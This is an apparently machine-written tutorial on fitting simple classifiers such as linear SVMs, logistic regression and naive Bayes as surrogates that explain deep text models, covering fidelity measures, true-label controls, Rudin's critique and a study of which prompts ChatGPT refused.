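# Explaining Deep Text Models with SVM, Nearest-Neighbour and Naive Bayes Surrogates

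## Deep text models, simple classifiers and the idea of a surrogate

Text classification means sorting texts into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam, or sport and politics. Deep neural networks, including large language models, now do much of this work, but they return a label without a reason that a person could read. One response is to train a much simpler classifier, called a *surrogate*, to reproduce the network's labels. A person can then inspect the surrogate for an explanation of those labels, known as a surrogate explanation.

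Labelling film reviews positive or negative can serve as the running example. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan applied three standard learning methods to this task. All three beat the human-produced baselines but did worse than such methods do when sorting texts by topic. A critic can condemn a film in mostly kind words ("a wonderful cast, a gifted director, and a complete waste of both"), so counting words is not always enough to classify a review.

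### What a deep model does with a review

A deep text model first cuts the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. It then passes those numbers through a stack of layers. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write the whole model as one function applied after another:

$$f(x) = f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$$

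Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. In the networks behind current language models, the layers also combine information from different positions in the text, so the numbers for "good" are different after "not" than after "very". The last layer computes a score for each label. A language model asked to classify a text similarly scores the words in its vocabulary, including "positive" and "negative", as possible next words.

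The model's parameters are the weights in all those sums, and anyone with the file can print them. But a parameter deep in the stack multiplies an unnamed quantity that earlier layers computed from other unnamed quantities. No single number measures how far "superb" pushes a review towards positive, and that effect changes with the rest of the text. Samek and colleagues point out that some neurons respond to only a few inputs while others respond to many more, so a prediction mixes effects specific to one text with effects common to many.

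The *target model* is the deep text model whose decisions need explaining. Its *predicted labels* are the labels it assigns, right or wrong. The *true labels* are the ones in the dataset, which usually come from people.

### Reviews as rows of numbers

Simple classifiers need simple input, usually a *bag of words*, which records which words a text contains and how often, but not their order. For example, "Not bad, in fact very good" and "Not good, in fact very bad" have the same bag of words. A surrogate that sees only the bag must give both sentences the same label, whatever its weights. If the deep model gives them opposite labels, as it can, the surrogate will misreport one of them.

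Raw counts also give too much room to words that turn up everywhere. *TF-IDF* (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this by scaling a count up when the word is rare in the collection and down when it is common. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, give the standard formula for word *j* in text *i*:

$$x_{ij} = \mathrm{tf}_{ij} \times \log\frac{n}{n_j}$$

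Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, *n* is the number of texts in the collection, and *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of texts that contain the word. If "film" appears in 1,800 of 2,000 reviews and "tedious" in 40, their multipliers are about 0.11 and 3.9 with natural logarithms, so one "tedious" outweighs more than thirty uses of "film". A word that appears in every review has a multiplier of log 1, which is zero, so it has no weight.

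Many classifiers output a *class probability*, a number between 0 and 1 for each label. The *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other, are often easier to work with. A review with a 50% chance of being positive has log-odds of 0; at 90% they are about 2.2, at 99% about 4.6, and at 10% about −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so evidence can be added on this scale while the probability stays between 0 and 1. For example, two words that each add 1 to the log-odds add 2 together.

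### Four classifiers that a person can read

A *linear support vector machine* (SVM) gives every word a weight, multiplies each weight by the word's count or TF-IDF value in a review, and adds the results. The total is a score rather than a probability, and the review is labelled positive or negative depending on which side of a threshold it falls. Training finds the weights that leave the widest gap between positive and negative reviews, with a penalty for reviews on the wrong side. A person can sort the vocabulary by weight to see which words favour each label.

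*Logistic regression* (the "maximum entropy classification" of Pang and colleagues) computes the same sort of weighted sum but treats it as the log-odds of the positive class, so each weight can be read as a change in log-odds. If the input is plain word counts and "superb" has a weight of 0.7, each further "superb" adds 0.7 to the log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds that the review is positive.

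*Naive Bayes* uses word counts to estimate how probable each word is in each class. It combines those probabilities as if words occurred independently of one another once the class is known. This assumption is false, which is why the method is called "naive". A person can look up and compare how probable "tedious" is in positive and negative reviews.

*k-nearest neighbours* learns no weights. It stores the labelled reviews, finds the *k* most similar to a new one, and classifies it by a vote among their labels. A person can inspect these neighbours, but Martens and Provost doubt that this explains much, since a list of similar documents does not show which words made them similar.

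### One classifier, three different jobs

Given 2,000 film reviews, one could use a simple classifier, such as logistic regression on a bag of words, in three ways that people often confuse.

A simple classifier is a surrogate explanation only when it is fitted to another model's predicted labels and read as an account of that model. For example, if a logistic regression is trained on the labels a deep model predicts for a collection of reviews, mistakes included, its weights describe how words go with the deep model's decisions. If it is trained on the true labels instead, its weights describe how words go with opinions in that collection and give no information about the deep model. If the logistic regression labels new reviews in place of the deep model, it is a replacement, and its weights are the actual reasons for the decisions.

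A replacement for the target model needs accuracy, meaning agreement with the true labels, whereas a surrogate needs *fidelity*, meaning agreement with the target model's outputs on texts not used to fit the surrogate. Correcting the target model's mistakes would make a surrogate worse, because it would lower the surrogate's fidelity.

The true-label classifier is easy to confuse with the surrogate because the two look alike when the target model is good. If the target model is right on 95% of reviews, the two sets of labels differ on one review in twenty, and most of the weights will be similar. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method based on comparing the two. It trains the same kind of readable model twice on the same data, once on a black box's risk scores (the "mimic model") and once on actual outcomes (the "outcome model"), and examines where they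 differ. One of its cases was a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The published data had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give importance to unused features, because they carried information about shootings. Anyone who read the outcome model as an explanation of the score would have wrongly concluded that the score used those features.

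In a second check, Tan and colleagues applied their mimic model to a published scoring rule for weapon possession, which gives 3, 1 and 1 points to three circumstances of a police stop. The model recovered those numbers exactly. This is reassuring, but the case was easy because the rule is a sum of separate contributions, a form that their readable model can express and that no deep text model has.

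For film reviews, the distinction matters most for *dataset artefacts*, words or patterns that go with a label in the data without being a sound reason for it. Suppose most of the positive reviews came from a fan site that prints "newsletter" at the foot of every page. A classifier trained on true labels will give "newsletter" a large positive weight, which exposes a flaw in the data. Only the surrogate provides evidence about whether the deep model also relies on the word.

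### From extracted trees to single decisions

Surrogates are older than deep learning in its current form. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a label. TREPAN replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. When it has too few examples to choose the next question well, it generates more by drawing each feature's value at random from the range seen in training, and uses the network to label those as well. It grows the tree where the potential gain in fidelity is largest, and in the experiments it stopped at 15 questions.

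On four datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. They were also more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right on 84.5% of cases, the extracted tree on 81.8%, and a conventional tree on 71.0%. So a surrogate can also be a decent replacement for its network, although that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The problems were small, with at most 64 features and networks with a single hidden layer, and none involved text. Generating examples one feature at a time would work poorly for reviews, because words drawn independently make gibberish.

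Martens and Provost tried the tree approach on text some fifteen years later, with poor results. They used 25,706 web pages, a vocabulary of 73,730 words, and SVMs that flagged adult content so that advertisers could avoid it. A tree fitted to the SVM's predicted labels had 327 nodes and still reached a fidelity of only 87%. The linear SVM could in principle be read by listing its most heavily weighted words, but it took more than 2,000 of them to account for even half of the pages examined, far too many to read.

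They chose to explain one decision at a time instead of the whole model. They defined an explanation as a set of words in the document such that deleting all of them changes the label, but deleting only some of them does not. Removing part of an input and recording how the output changes is called *ablation*. With sets of up to 30 words allowed, their search found an explanation for 84% of the test pages under the linear SVM, and the shortest one had about 15 words on average. For one page the set included "welcome", which makes sense because adult sites often greet visitors and ask them to confirm their age. This method isn't a surrogate, because it doesn't fit a second model.

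*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) brought the two lines of work together with LIME. LIME fits a small linear model to the target model's outputs on altered copies of one text, and presents the linear model's weights as the explanation. Each weight is an *attribution*, a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to the decision. The linear model uses the presence or absence of words as its features, even when the target model uses features that are much harder to read.

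A tree like TREPAN's is a *global surrogate*, one model fitted to the target model's outputs over a whole collection of texts. LIME produces a *local surrogate*, fitted only to altered versions of one text to explain one decision. The two can disagree without either being wrong. For example, "predictable" may count against a film in most reviews but in its favour in a review that says "never predictable". Ribeiro and colleagues state that fidelity around one text does not imply fidelity overall.

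### Why not use the readable model from the start?

The best-known criticism of explaining black-box models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that an explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is therefore wrong a tenth of the time, and Rudin concludes that one can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

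That step seems too quick, at least for labels, because one can run both models on any given review and see whether they agree. But Rudin is still right that a surrogate can agree with the original model almost everywhere and rely on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that doesn't take race as an input. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

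Rudin's alternative is to build a readable model from the start, and she argues that this usually sacrifices little accuracy. Three short rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest in Florida data about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that many different models often reach nearly the same accuracy on a task. This gives a general reason to expect such cases, because it leaves room to pick a model that people can follow. Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal with the burden of proof on the deployer.

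It is less clear how far Rudin's claim about the accuracy of interpretable models applies to text. She makes it most firmly for structured data with meaningful features, which film reviews are not. The web-page study gives her some support, since the linear SVM classified 96.2% of test pages correctly and the more complex nonlinear one 93.3%. But that linear model had 73,730 possible words to weigh, and no bag-of-words model can distinguish "not bad, very good" from "not good, very bad". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the accuracy claim needs testing case by case, which seems right here.

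Another reply accepts Rudin's argument but limits its scope to people who are choosing a model. An auditor, a regulator or a journalist usually arrives after someone else has chosen. Sokol and Flach (2021) note in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that existing, inaccessible or legacy systems can only be explained after the fact. Yadav and Moshkovitz (2022), in *XAudit*, formalise a setting in which the owner keeps the model confidential and the auditor learns about it only by sending queries. Tan and colleagues assume even less access, with only a file of past decisions and no access to the model itself. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that are merely secret. A commercial language model behind a paid interface is both, and the auditor cannot replace it with a rule list.

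But the reply does not cover every surrogate. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that whoever supplies a local explanation can shape it in many ways without being detected, and can pick the version that suits them. A surrogate the deployer supplies is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than one the auditor fits on texts the auditor has chosen.

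Even then, it is best to treat the result as a hypothesis. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends approximate explanations in science because they generate hypotheses that people can test. The paper considers open models and excludes proprietary ones, but an auditor who can send queries can work the same way. If the surrogate puts a heavy weight on "newsletter", the auditor can delete the word from a few hundred reviews, send them back to the target model, and count how many labels change.

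## Building a surrogate and measuring its agreement with the network

Building a surrogate is ordinary classifier training with one substitution: the target model's outputs take the place of the true labels. Vidal and Ferry write the task as a minimisation:

$$\min_{g}\; L(g,f) + \alpha R(g)$$

Here *f* is the target model and *g* is the surrogate. *L* measures how far their outputs differ, *R* measures the surrogate's complexity (for example, the number of words with a non-zero weight), and α sets how much disagreement to accept for a simpler surrogate.

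In practice *L* is nearly always an average over a finite set of texts, so a good value guarantees nothing about other texts. Some models allow stronger guarantees. For example, Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that turns a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, into the smallest single tree with exactly the same outputs. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A bag-of-words surrogate of a deep text model would fail such a check anyway, because it ignores word order. Its agreement with the model therefore has to be measured on samples of text, and the result depends on several choices.

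### Choosing the texts

The surrogate needs no true labels, so any texts that can be run through the target model will do, but they should resemble the texts the model handles in use, because a fidelity figure holds only for the kind of text on which it was measured. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about converting small language models into logic circuits, but it also includes a plain surrogate as a reference, a logistic regression on counts of word pieces. The task was to sort tweets into four emotions. The surrogate gave the same label as DistilGPT2, a small language model, on 65.3% of held-out tweets from the same collection and 42.8% of tweets from other collections. For a shortened version of the language model BERT, the figures were 68.7% and 47.3%.

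Texts that the target model has not trained on are also better for fitting a surrogate. The BERT model labelled 99.7% of its training tweets correctly, but only 80.0% of the test tweets. Its predicted labels on the training tweets were therefore nearly identical to the true labels, and a surrogate fitted to them could learn very little about this network in particular. For a commercial language model with secret training data, the safest choice is probably text written after the model was released.

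### Recording labels or log-odds

For each text, one can record either the predicted label alone, called a *hard label*, or the log-odds behind it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) gives the example of two inputs with target probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. Both get the same hard label, although their log-odds are 0.04 and 4.6. A surrogate fitted to hard labels cannot learn that the target model's probability for one of them was close to 0.5.

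Log-odds are easy to get from a language model if its interface reveals a few probabilities, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, explain. The model computes a score *s* for every possible next token, and the logarithm of a token's probability is that score minus a constant *C*. The constant depends on the whole vocabulary, which the interface does not reveal, but it is the same for every token and drops out of the difference:

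$$\log P(\text{positive}) - \log P(\text{negative}) = (s_{\text{pos}} - C) - (s_{\text{neg}} - C) = s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}}$$

Not every interface provides these probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues could get them for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but not for the GPT-5 and Claude families, so an auditor of those two families has to work with hard labels.

It is uncertain how much agreement a surrogate loses by learning from the network's hard labels instead of its probabilities. Burger fitted logistic surrogates with each around 50 points near the decision boundary of a small network. The average squared gap between surrogate and network probabilities was practically the same, 0.0536 with hard labels and 0.0537 with probabilities. But the inputs had only two features, and each surrogate learned from 3,000 queries, enough for the labels alone to trace the boundary closely.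 A bag of words has thousands of features, most of them rare, so the loss is probably larger for film reviews.

Log-odds are also preferable because they carry information about the model on every review, whereas an accurate model's hard labels rarely differ from the true labels.

### Choosing features and fitting

The features limit how closely a surrogate can match the network, even with more texts or better fitting. One way to find this limit is to fit a more flexible model to the same features. Tan and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. On its ten-point scale, their readable surrogate had a typical error of 2.01 points, and a random forest did no better, at 2.02. Data from 3,000 more people reduced the readable model's error only to 1.98. They concluded that the data probably lacked features that COMPAS uses. Similarly, if a random forest on a bag of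 words matches a deep text model no better than logistic regression does, the deep model is probably using word order or context, which the bag of words omits.

The fitting itself is routine. With log-odds as the target, one can choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(\ell_f(x_i) - b - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

where *ℓ<sub>f</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the target model's log-odds for text *i* and *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the count or TF-IDF value of word *j* in it. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which shortens the list a person has to read. A linear SVM or naive Bayes in its standard form takes hard labels instead. One tunes α on some of the texts and keeps others untouched for the final test, because a surrogate with thousands of weights can match the texts it was fitted to almost perfectly without matching any others.

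### Measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is the share of *n* held-out texts on which the two labels match:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

This number misleads when one label is common. Suppose the network calls 900 of 1,000 texts negative. A surrogate that labels every text negative agrees with it 90% of the time and explains nothing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

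$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_c p_f(c)\, p_g(c)$$

Here *p<sub>f</sub>(c)* and *p<sub>g</sub>(c)* are the shares of texts to which the network and the surrogate give label *c*. For the constant surrogate, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is zero. A surrogate that labels as positive 60 of the network's 100 positives and 60 texts that the network labels negative also agrees on 900 texts, but its expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.804, so its kappa is 0.49.

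| | Always negative | Finds 60 of 100 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

The last row shows macro-F1, a common alternative. For each label, the F1 score is twice the number of texts that both models give that label, divided by the number the network gives it plus the number the surrogate gives it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) reports that its if-then rules reproduced the decisions of a four-label newsgroup classifier with a macro-F1 of 0.80. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) also uses macro-F1.

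In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), giving every article the most common urgency label would have been about 74% accurate. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs reached 72.4%, compared with the larger model's 67.7%, so its apparent advantage may not mean it was better at judging urgency.

For log-odds the usual measure is *R-squared*, the share of the variation in the network's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces:

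$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(\ell_f(x_i) - \ell_g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(\ell_f(x_i) - \bar{\ell}_f\big)^2}$$

An *R*² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no improvement on giving every text the network's average log-odds. Burger's "Target-Model Skill" has the same form but uses probabilities instead of log-odds and any chosen reference predictor instead of the average. Some studies, including one by Chlenski and colleagues, report the squared correlation *r*² instead, which is more lenient because it ignores differences of scale. If the network's log-odds average zero and the surrogate's are always half as large, *r*² is 1 but *R*² is 0.75. The direction of the scale also varies between papers. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as a loss, so lower is better.

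An SVM's score has no natural scale, which makes *rank correlation* more suitable. Kendall's version counts the pairs of texts that both models put in the same order (*N*<sub>same</sub>) and in opposite orders (*N*<sub>opp</sub>):

$$\tau = \frac{N_{\text{same}} - N_{\text{opp}}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

With no ties, a τ of 0.6 means the models order 80% of pairs the same way. Work on kernel machines as surrogates also uses rank correlation.

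All these measures are averages, which easy texts can dominate. In Burger's experiment, squared disagreement close to the points being explained was 0.1094, twice the overall 0.0536. Only 4.3% of the test inputs lay that close, so they had little effect on the overall figure. For film reviews, one could report fidelity separately for reviews on which the network's log-odds are near zero. A decision tree makes this kind of breakdown easy. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines fidelity for each leaf as the estimated probability that the target model gives that leaf's label.

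### The same classifier fitted to true labels

None of these measures shows whether the surrogate has captured the network's behaviour or only patterns in the dataset. The true-label classifier described earlier can serve as a control for this, though most studies of surrogates omit this step. The classifier must be trained on the same texts as the surrogate, with the same features and penalty, and then scored for agreement with the network.

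Suppose the network is wrong on 5% of held-out reviews and the control on 15%. With only two labels, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on between 10% and 20% of reviews. The control therefore agrees with the network on 80% to 90% of reviews, even though it was not trained on the network's predictions. A surrogate with a fidelity of 88% may thus have learned nothing specific to the network.

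Li and colleagues ran a similar control, though for a different purpose. They fitted their main surrogates only to training texts that the network had labelled correctly. They then refitted the tweet surrogate to all the training tweets, including the 6.9% that DistilGPT2 had got wrong. Adding the network's mistakes barely changed agreement on test tweets, which rose from 65.3% to 65.5%. The control is imperfect because the network's successes determined which tweets were in the first training set.

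Using log-odds does not remove the problem. Chlenski and colleagues compared the log-odds of eleven language models, two at a time, on yes-or-no questions about short passages. Their "surrogates" were language models, not simple classifiers, but the statistics work the same way. The median *r*² was 0.718 overall, 0.498 among questions whose true answer was yes, and 0.407 among those whose true answer was no. When they kept only questions that both models answered correctly, it fell to about 0.2. Part of this fall occurs because correlations shrink when the range of values narrows. But any two good classifiers give high log-odds to one class and low log-odds to the other, and that alone produces a sizeable correlation. For film reviews, one should therefore compute *R*² separately for positive and negative reviews.

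### Where predicted and true labels differ

The most telling texts are those the network gets wrong. Call this set *M*. The surrogate's agreement on the network's errors is

$$E = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

It is tempting to treat a high *E* as proof that the surrogate has picked up the network's habits, but this measure needs the control too. Li and colleagues also tested a surrogate on sentences from film reviews. DistilGPT2 was wrong on 11.7% of them, the surrogate was wrong on 23.7%, and the two disagreed on 21.2%. With two labels, these figures fix how often both were wrong:

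$$\frac{11.7 + 23.7 - 21.2}{2} = 7.1\%$$

The surrogate repeated about 61% of the network's mistakes (7.1 out of 11.7), although its training labels contained none of them. Some sentences, such as harsh verdicts phrased in kind words, presumably mislead both models.

The comparison that matters is therefore how much higher *E* is for the surrogate than for the control. If the surrogate repeats 75 of the network's 100 mistakes and the control repeats 61, the extra 14 are evidence that the surrogate learned something from the network. With only 100 mistakes, each share has a standard error of four to five percentage points, so a smaller difference would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the network is 95% accurate, collecting 1,000 mistakes takes 20,000 labelled reviews. Fewer would be needed if the reviews were harder, but the result would then apply to harder reviews.

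*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) makes this comparison on a large scale in particle physics. It trains small neural networks to recognise the traces of a particular particle, each with and without the outputs of a larger "teacher" network. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the student trained with the teacher repeated more of that teacher's mistakes than the one trained without it. Where two teachers disagreed about whether to accept a false trace, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. The same test would work for text, by fitting surrogates to two different networks and checking whether each follows its own network where the two disagree.

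One student with only about a thousand parameters matched its teacher no more closely when trained on the teacher's outputs than when trained without them. The paper's explanation is that the student was too small to learn what those outputs added. A bag-of-words surrogate may have a similar limitation. It has plenty of weights but can't represent the word combinations that distinguish a deep model's decisions, which would be consistent with the tiny gain Li and colleagues found.

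One can also compare the surrogate and the control word by word. If "newsletter" has about the same weight in both, the surrogate adds no evidence that the network uses the word. The surrogate may give it that weight only because the word is more common in positive reviews, most of which the network labels correctly. A clear difference is more informative. To judge whether a difference was real, Tan and colleagues refitted both models many times on different splits of the data and computed a 95% confidence interval for each feature. They had at most a few dozen features, but with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, about 1,000 would fall outside such intervals by chance. For text, the differences are therefore best used to choose which words to test by ablation.

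### Eshbaugh's linearity score

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, ran what amounts to the true-label control on networks that predict a quantity instead of a label. The paper's "linearity score" is the *R*² between a network *f* and the linear model *g* that best imitates it:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

The score is near 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs reproduces the network's output almost completely, and near 0 when it reproduces almost none of it. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on data from the curve *y = x* sin *x*. The network fitted the curve well (*R*² of 0.98), and the linearity score was −0.01, as expected for a function so far from a straight line.

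On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, high enough for the surrogate to count as faithful by the usual standard. Eshbaugh also measured how well each model predicted the actual costs. The network had an *R*² of 0.87, a plain linear model fitted to the costs had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67.

The surrogate is meant to explain the network, not to predict costs, so 0.67 is not a failure in itself. The problem is the missing 8%. The network beat the plain linear model by using some non-linear pattern, which a linear surrogate has to leave out. The surrogate would therefore describe most of the network's behaviour well but omit what made the network worth using.

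If the network had predicted the average cost correctly for every type of customer, then with enough data the best linear fit to its predictions would also be the best linear fit to the costs. The gap between 0.67 and 0.78 shows that the two fits differed, so either the network's predictions departed systematically from the data or the sample was too small. A sensible first step would be to compare the two sets of weights.

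In a third test, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on districts with middle incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 in those districts and in the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. Despite similar fidelity in the middle and richest districts, the surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle districts but better than the network in the richest.

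These are small regression tasks with numerical rather than text inputs, and the networks have one or two hidden layers. The formula applies unchanged to a text classifier's log-odds, but the gaps may not be the same size.

### Fidelity against the number of terms

A surrogate with 20,000 weights may have high fidelity, but it is too large for a person to read. Raising the penalty α removes words, and the surrogate then usually agrees with the network less often. This trade-off between size and fidelity can be poor for text. The web-page tree described earlier was very large and still not very faithful.

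A more expressive surrogate can agree with the network more often, though not always by much. On the film-review sentences, the best logic circuit that Li and colleagues built from DistilGPT2 agreed with it 80.2% of the time, against 78.8% for the word-count surrogate. The gain was larger on the emotion tweets (71.0% against 65.3%) and larger still on tweets from other collections (62.3% against 42.8%), which suggests that the circuit captured more of how the network works. But the circuit is much harder to read. For a tweet of five words and a crying emoji, 61 of its conditions held in the last block alone, and Li and colleagues discuss the three that counted most. They point out that such a reading is exact for the circuit's own decisions, but the circuit disagreed with the network on 29% of the emotion tweets.

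It is common to show only a surrogate's top few terms, but its fidelity is measured using all of them. For example, a report might print the 20 heaviest words of a 2,000-word surrogate next to its fidelity of 88%. The right figure for that list is the fidelity of a surrogate refitted on only those 20 words, which might be 70%. It is better to fit surrogates with, say, 10, 30, 100 and 300 words, plot fidelity (preferably kappa) against length, and give readers the longest list they will read, with its own score. Plotting the control on the same axes shows at which lengths, if any, the surrogate agrees with the network more than a classifier that has never used the network's labels.

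## Reading the word weights of a linear SVM or logistic regression

A linear surrogate of a film-review classifier assigns a weight to each word in the vocabulary, and sorting the words by weight gives an explanation of the classifier. The meaning of the weights depends on how the surrogate was fitted.

### What each classifier minimises

Write *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* for the target model's predicted label on text *i*, with +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The surrogate's score *g(x<sub>i</sub>)* is a constant *b* plus the sum of each word's weight times its feature value. The product *m<sub>i</sub>* = *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* *g(x<sub>i</sub>)* is called the *margin*. It is positive when the surrogate agrees with the target model, and it grows as the score moves further from zero on the correct side. A linear SVM minimises

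$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\; 1-m_i)$$

and logistic regression with the same penalty on the weights minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right)$$

A small *C* makes the penalty relatively heavy, so *C* works in the opposite direction to the α used earlier.

The SVM's loss, the *hinge loss*, is zero once the margin reaches 1. A review with a margin of 2 therefore adds nothing to the SVM's total loss but adds 0.13 to the logistic regression's. At a margin of 0.5 the two losses are nearly equal (0.50 and 0.47), and at −1, where the surrogate disagrees with the target model, they are 2 and 1.31.

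An SVM's weights depend only on reviews with a margin of 1 or less. If "masterpiece" occurs only in reviews that other words already place well on the positive side, its weight is exactly zero, even if the target model responds strongly to it. In logistic regression, every review that contains the word influences its weight. Logistic weights are also in units of log-odds, while SVM weights can only be compared with one another.

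### From a weight to the words in one text

For any single text, the score splits exactly into one part per word:

$$g(x_i) = b + w_1x_{i1} + w_2x_{i2} + \dots$$

The product *w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>ij</sub>* is the contribution of word *j* to the score of text *i*. The words with the largest contributions describe the decision on that text, and they may be entirely different from the words with the largest weights, which describe the model as a whole.

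*Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline* is a tutorial for ELI5, a library that displays classifier weights. It trains logistic regression on word counts to sort newsgroup messages into four topics. The classifier learns from true labels rather than a deep model's predictions, but a surrogate's score is computed the same way. The seven words with the highest weights for medicine are "pitt", "doctor", "information", "disease", "treatment", "msg" and "health". None of them occurs in the message the tutorial examines, which is about kidney stones, but the classifier still gives it a 98.9% probability of being medical. The message's words contribute 8.958 to the score and the constant contributes −5.013, for a total of 3.945.

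"Pitt" looks like an artefact of the dataset, a fragment of email addresses. When the tutorial strips headers and footers from the messages and refits the classifier, accuracy falls from 89.1% to 85.2%. The words left in the kidney-stone message now contribute only 1.747, and unlikely words such as "do" and "my" have high weights.

The words that contribute most to a linear classifier's score may not matter to a deep model. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, tested this on news articles. Patil trained logistic regression on TF-IDF values and true labels, and ranked the words in each article by their contribution to the classifier's score. Patil then deleted the top supporting words and had DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, classify the remaining text. The deletions barely changed DeepSeek-R1's overall accuracy, which was 84.75%, compared with 84.7% on intact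 articles and 85.37% when random words were deleted.

One likely reason is redundancy, because an article about a football match has dozens of words that indicate its topic. Another is that Patil's classifier had learned from true labels, so its weights described the dataset rather than DeepSeek-R1. Label changes can also cancel out in the accuracy score. Compared with random deletion, deleting the supporting words changed about 7.3% of the labels, turning 276 correct answers wrong and 230 wrong answers correct.

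### Which words predicted a refusal by ChatGPT

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, used word weights to study which prompts ChatGPT refused. They collected its responses to 1,706 prompts and labelled each response by hand as compliance or refusal. They trained a classifier on these to recognise a refusal from the text of the response, and a version based on BERT was right 96.5% of the time. They then used this classifier to label ChatGPT's responses to 10,000 Quora questions. The questions came from a dataset that separates sincere questions from "insincere" ones, which are meant to shock, offend or state an opinion.

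Finally, they trained three models to predict the label from the question alone and tested them on 985 hand-labelled Quora questions. Logistic regression on TF-IDF values of one- to three-word phrases scored 73.9%, a random forest 72.2% and BERT 75.9%. The logistic regression is a global surrogate for ChatGPT's decision to comply or refuse, although its training labels include the other classifier's errors.

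Its strongest predictors of refusal included "trump", "stupid", and the plural group names "girls", "men", "indians" and "muslims". "What are", which often opens a request for a definition or a list, predicted compliance.

The meaning of these weights depends on what counted as a refusal. Reuter and Schulze found a continuum of responses, which they sorted into eight types and then reduced to two labels. Of the 646 hand-labelled responses they counted as refusals, 346 were outright rejections. In another 215, ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question, and in 61 it contradicted an assumption in the prompt. Asking why some group is stupid invites that kind of contradiction. The weights on group names may therefore partly reflect ChatGPT disputing an assumption, which many people would not call a refusal.

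The accuracy also needs a baseline. ChatGPT complied with 93% of about 400 sincere questions and 53% of about 600 insincere ones. Always guessing compliance would therefore be right on

$$\frac{0.93\times 400 + 0.53\times 600}{1000} = \frac{372+318}{1000} = 69\%$$

of them. Logistic regression improves on that by about five percentage points, or some 48 of the 985 test questions, and BERT by about seven. Cohen's kappa for the logistic regression depends on how often it predicted refusal. If it did so for between 15% and 31% of the questions, kappa would be between roughly 0.29 and 0.39.

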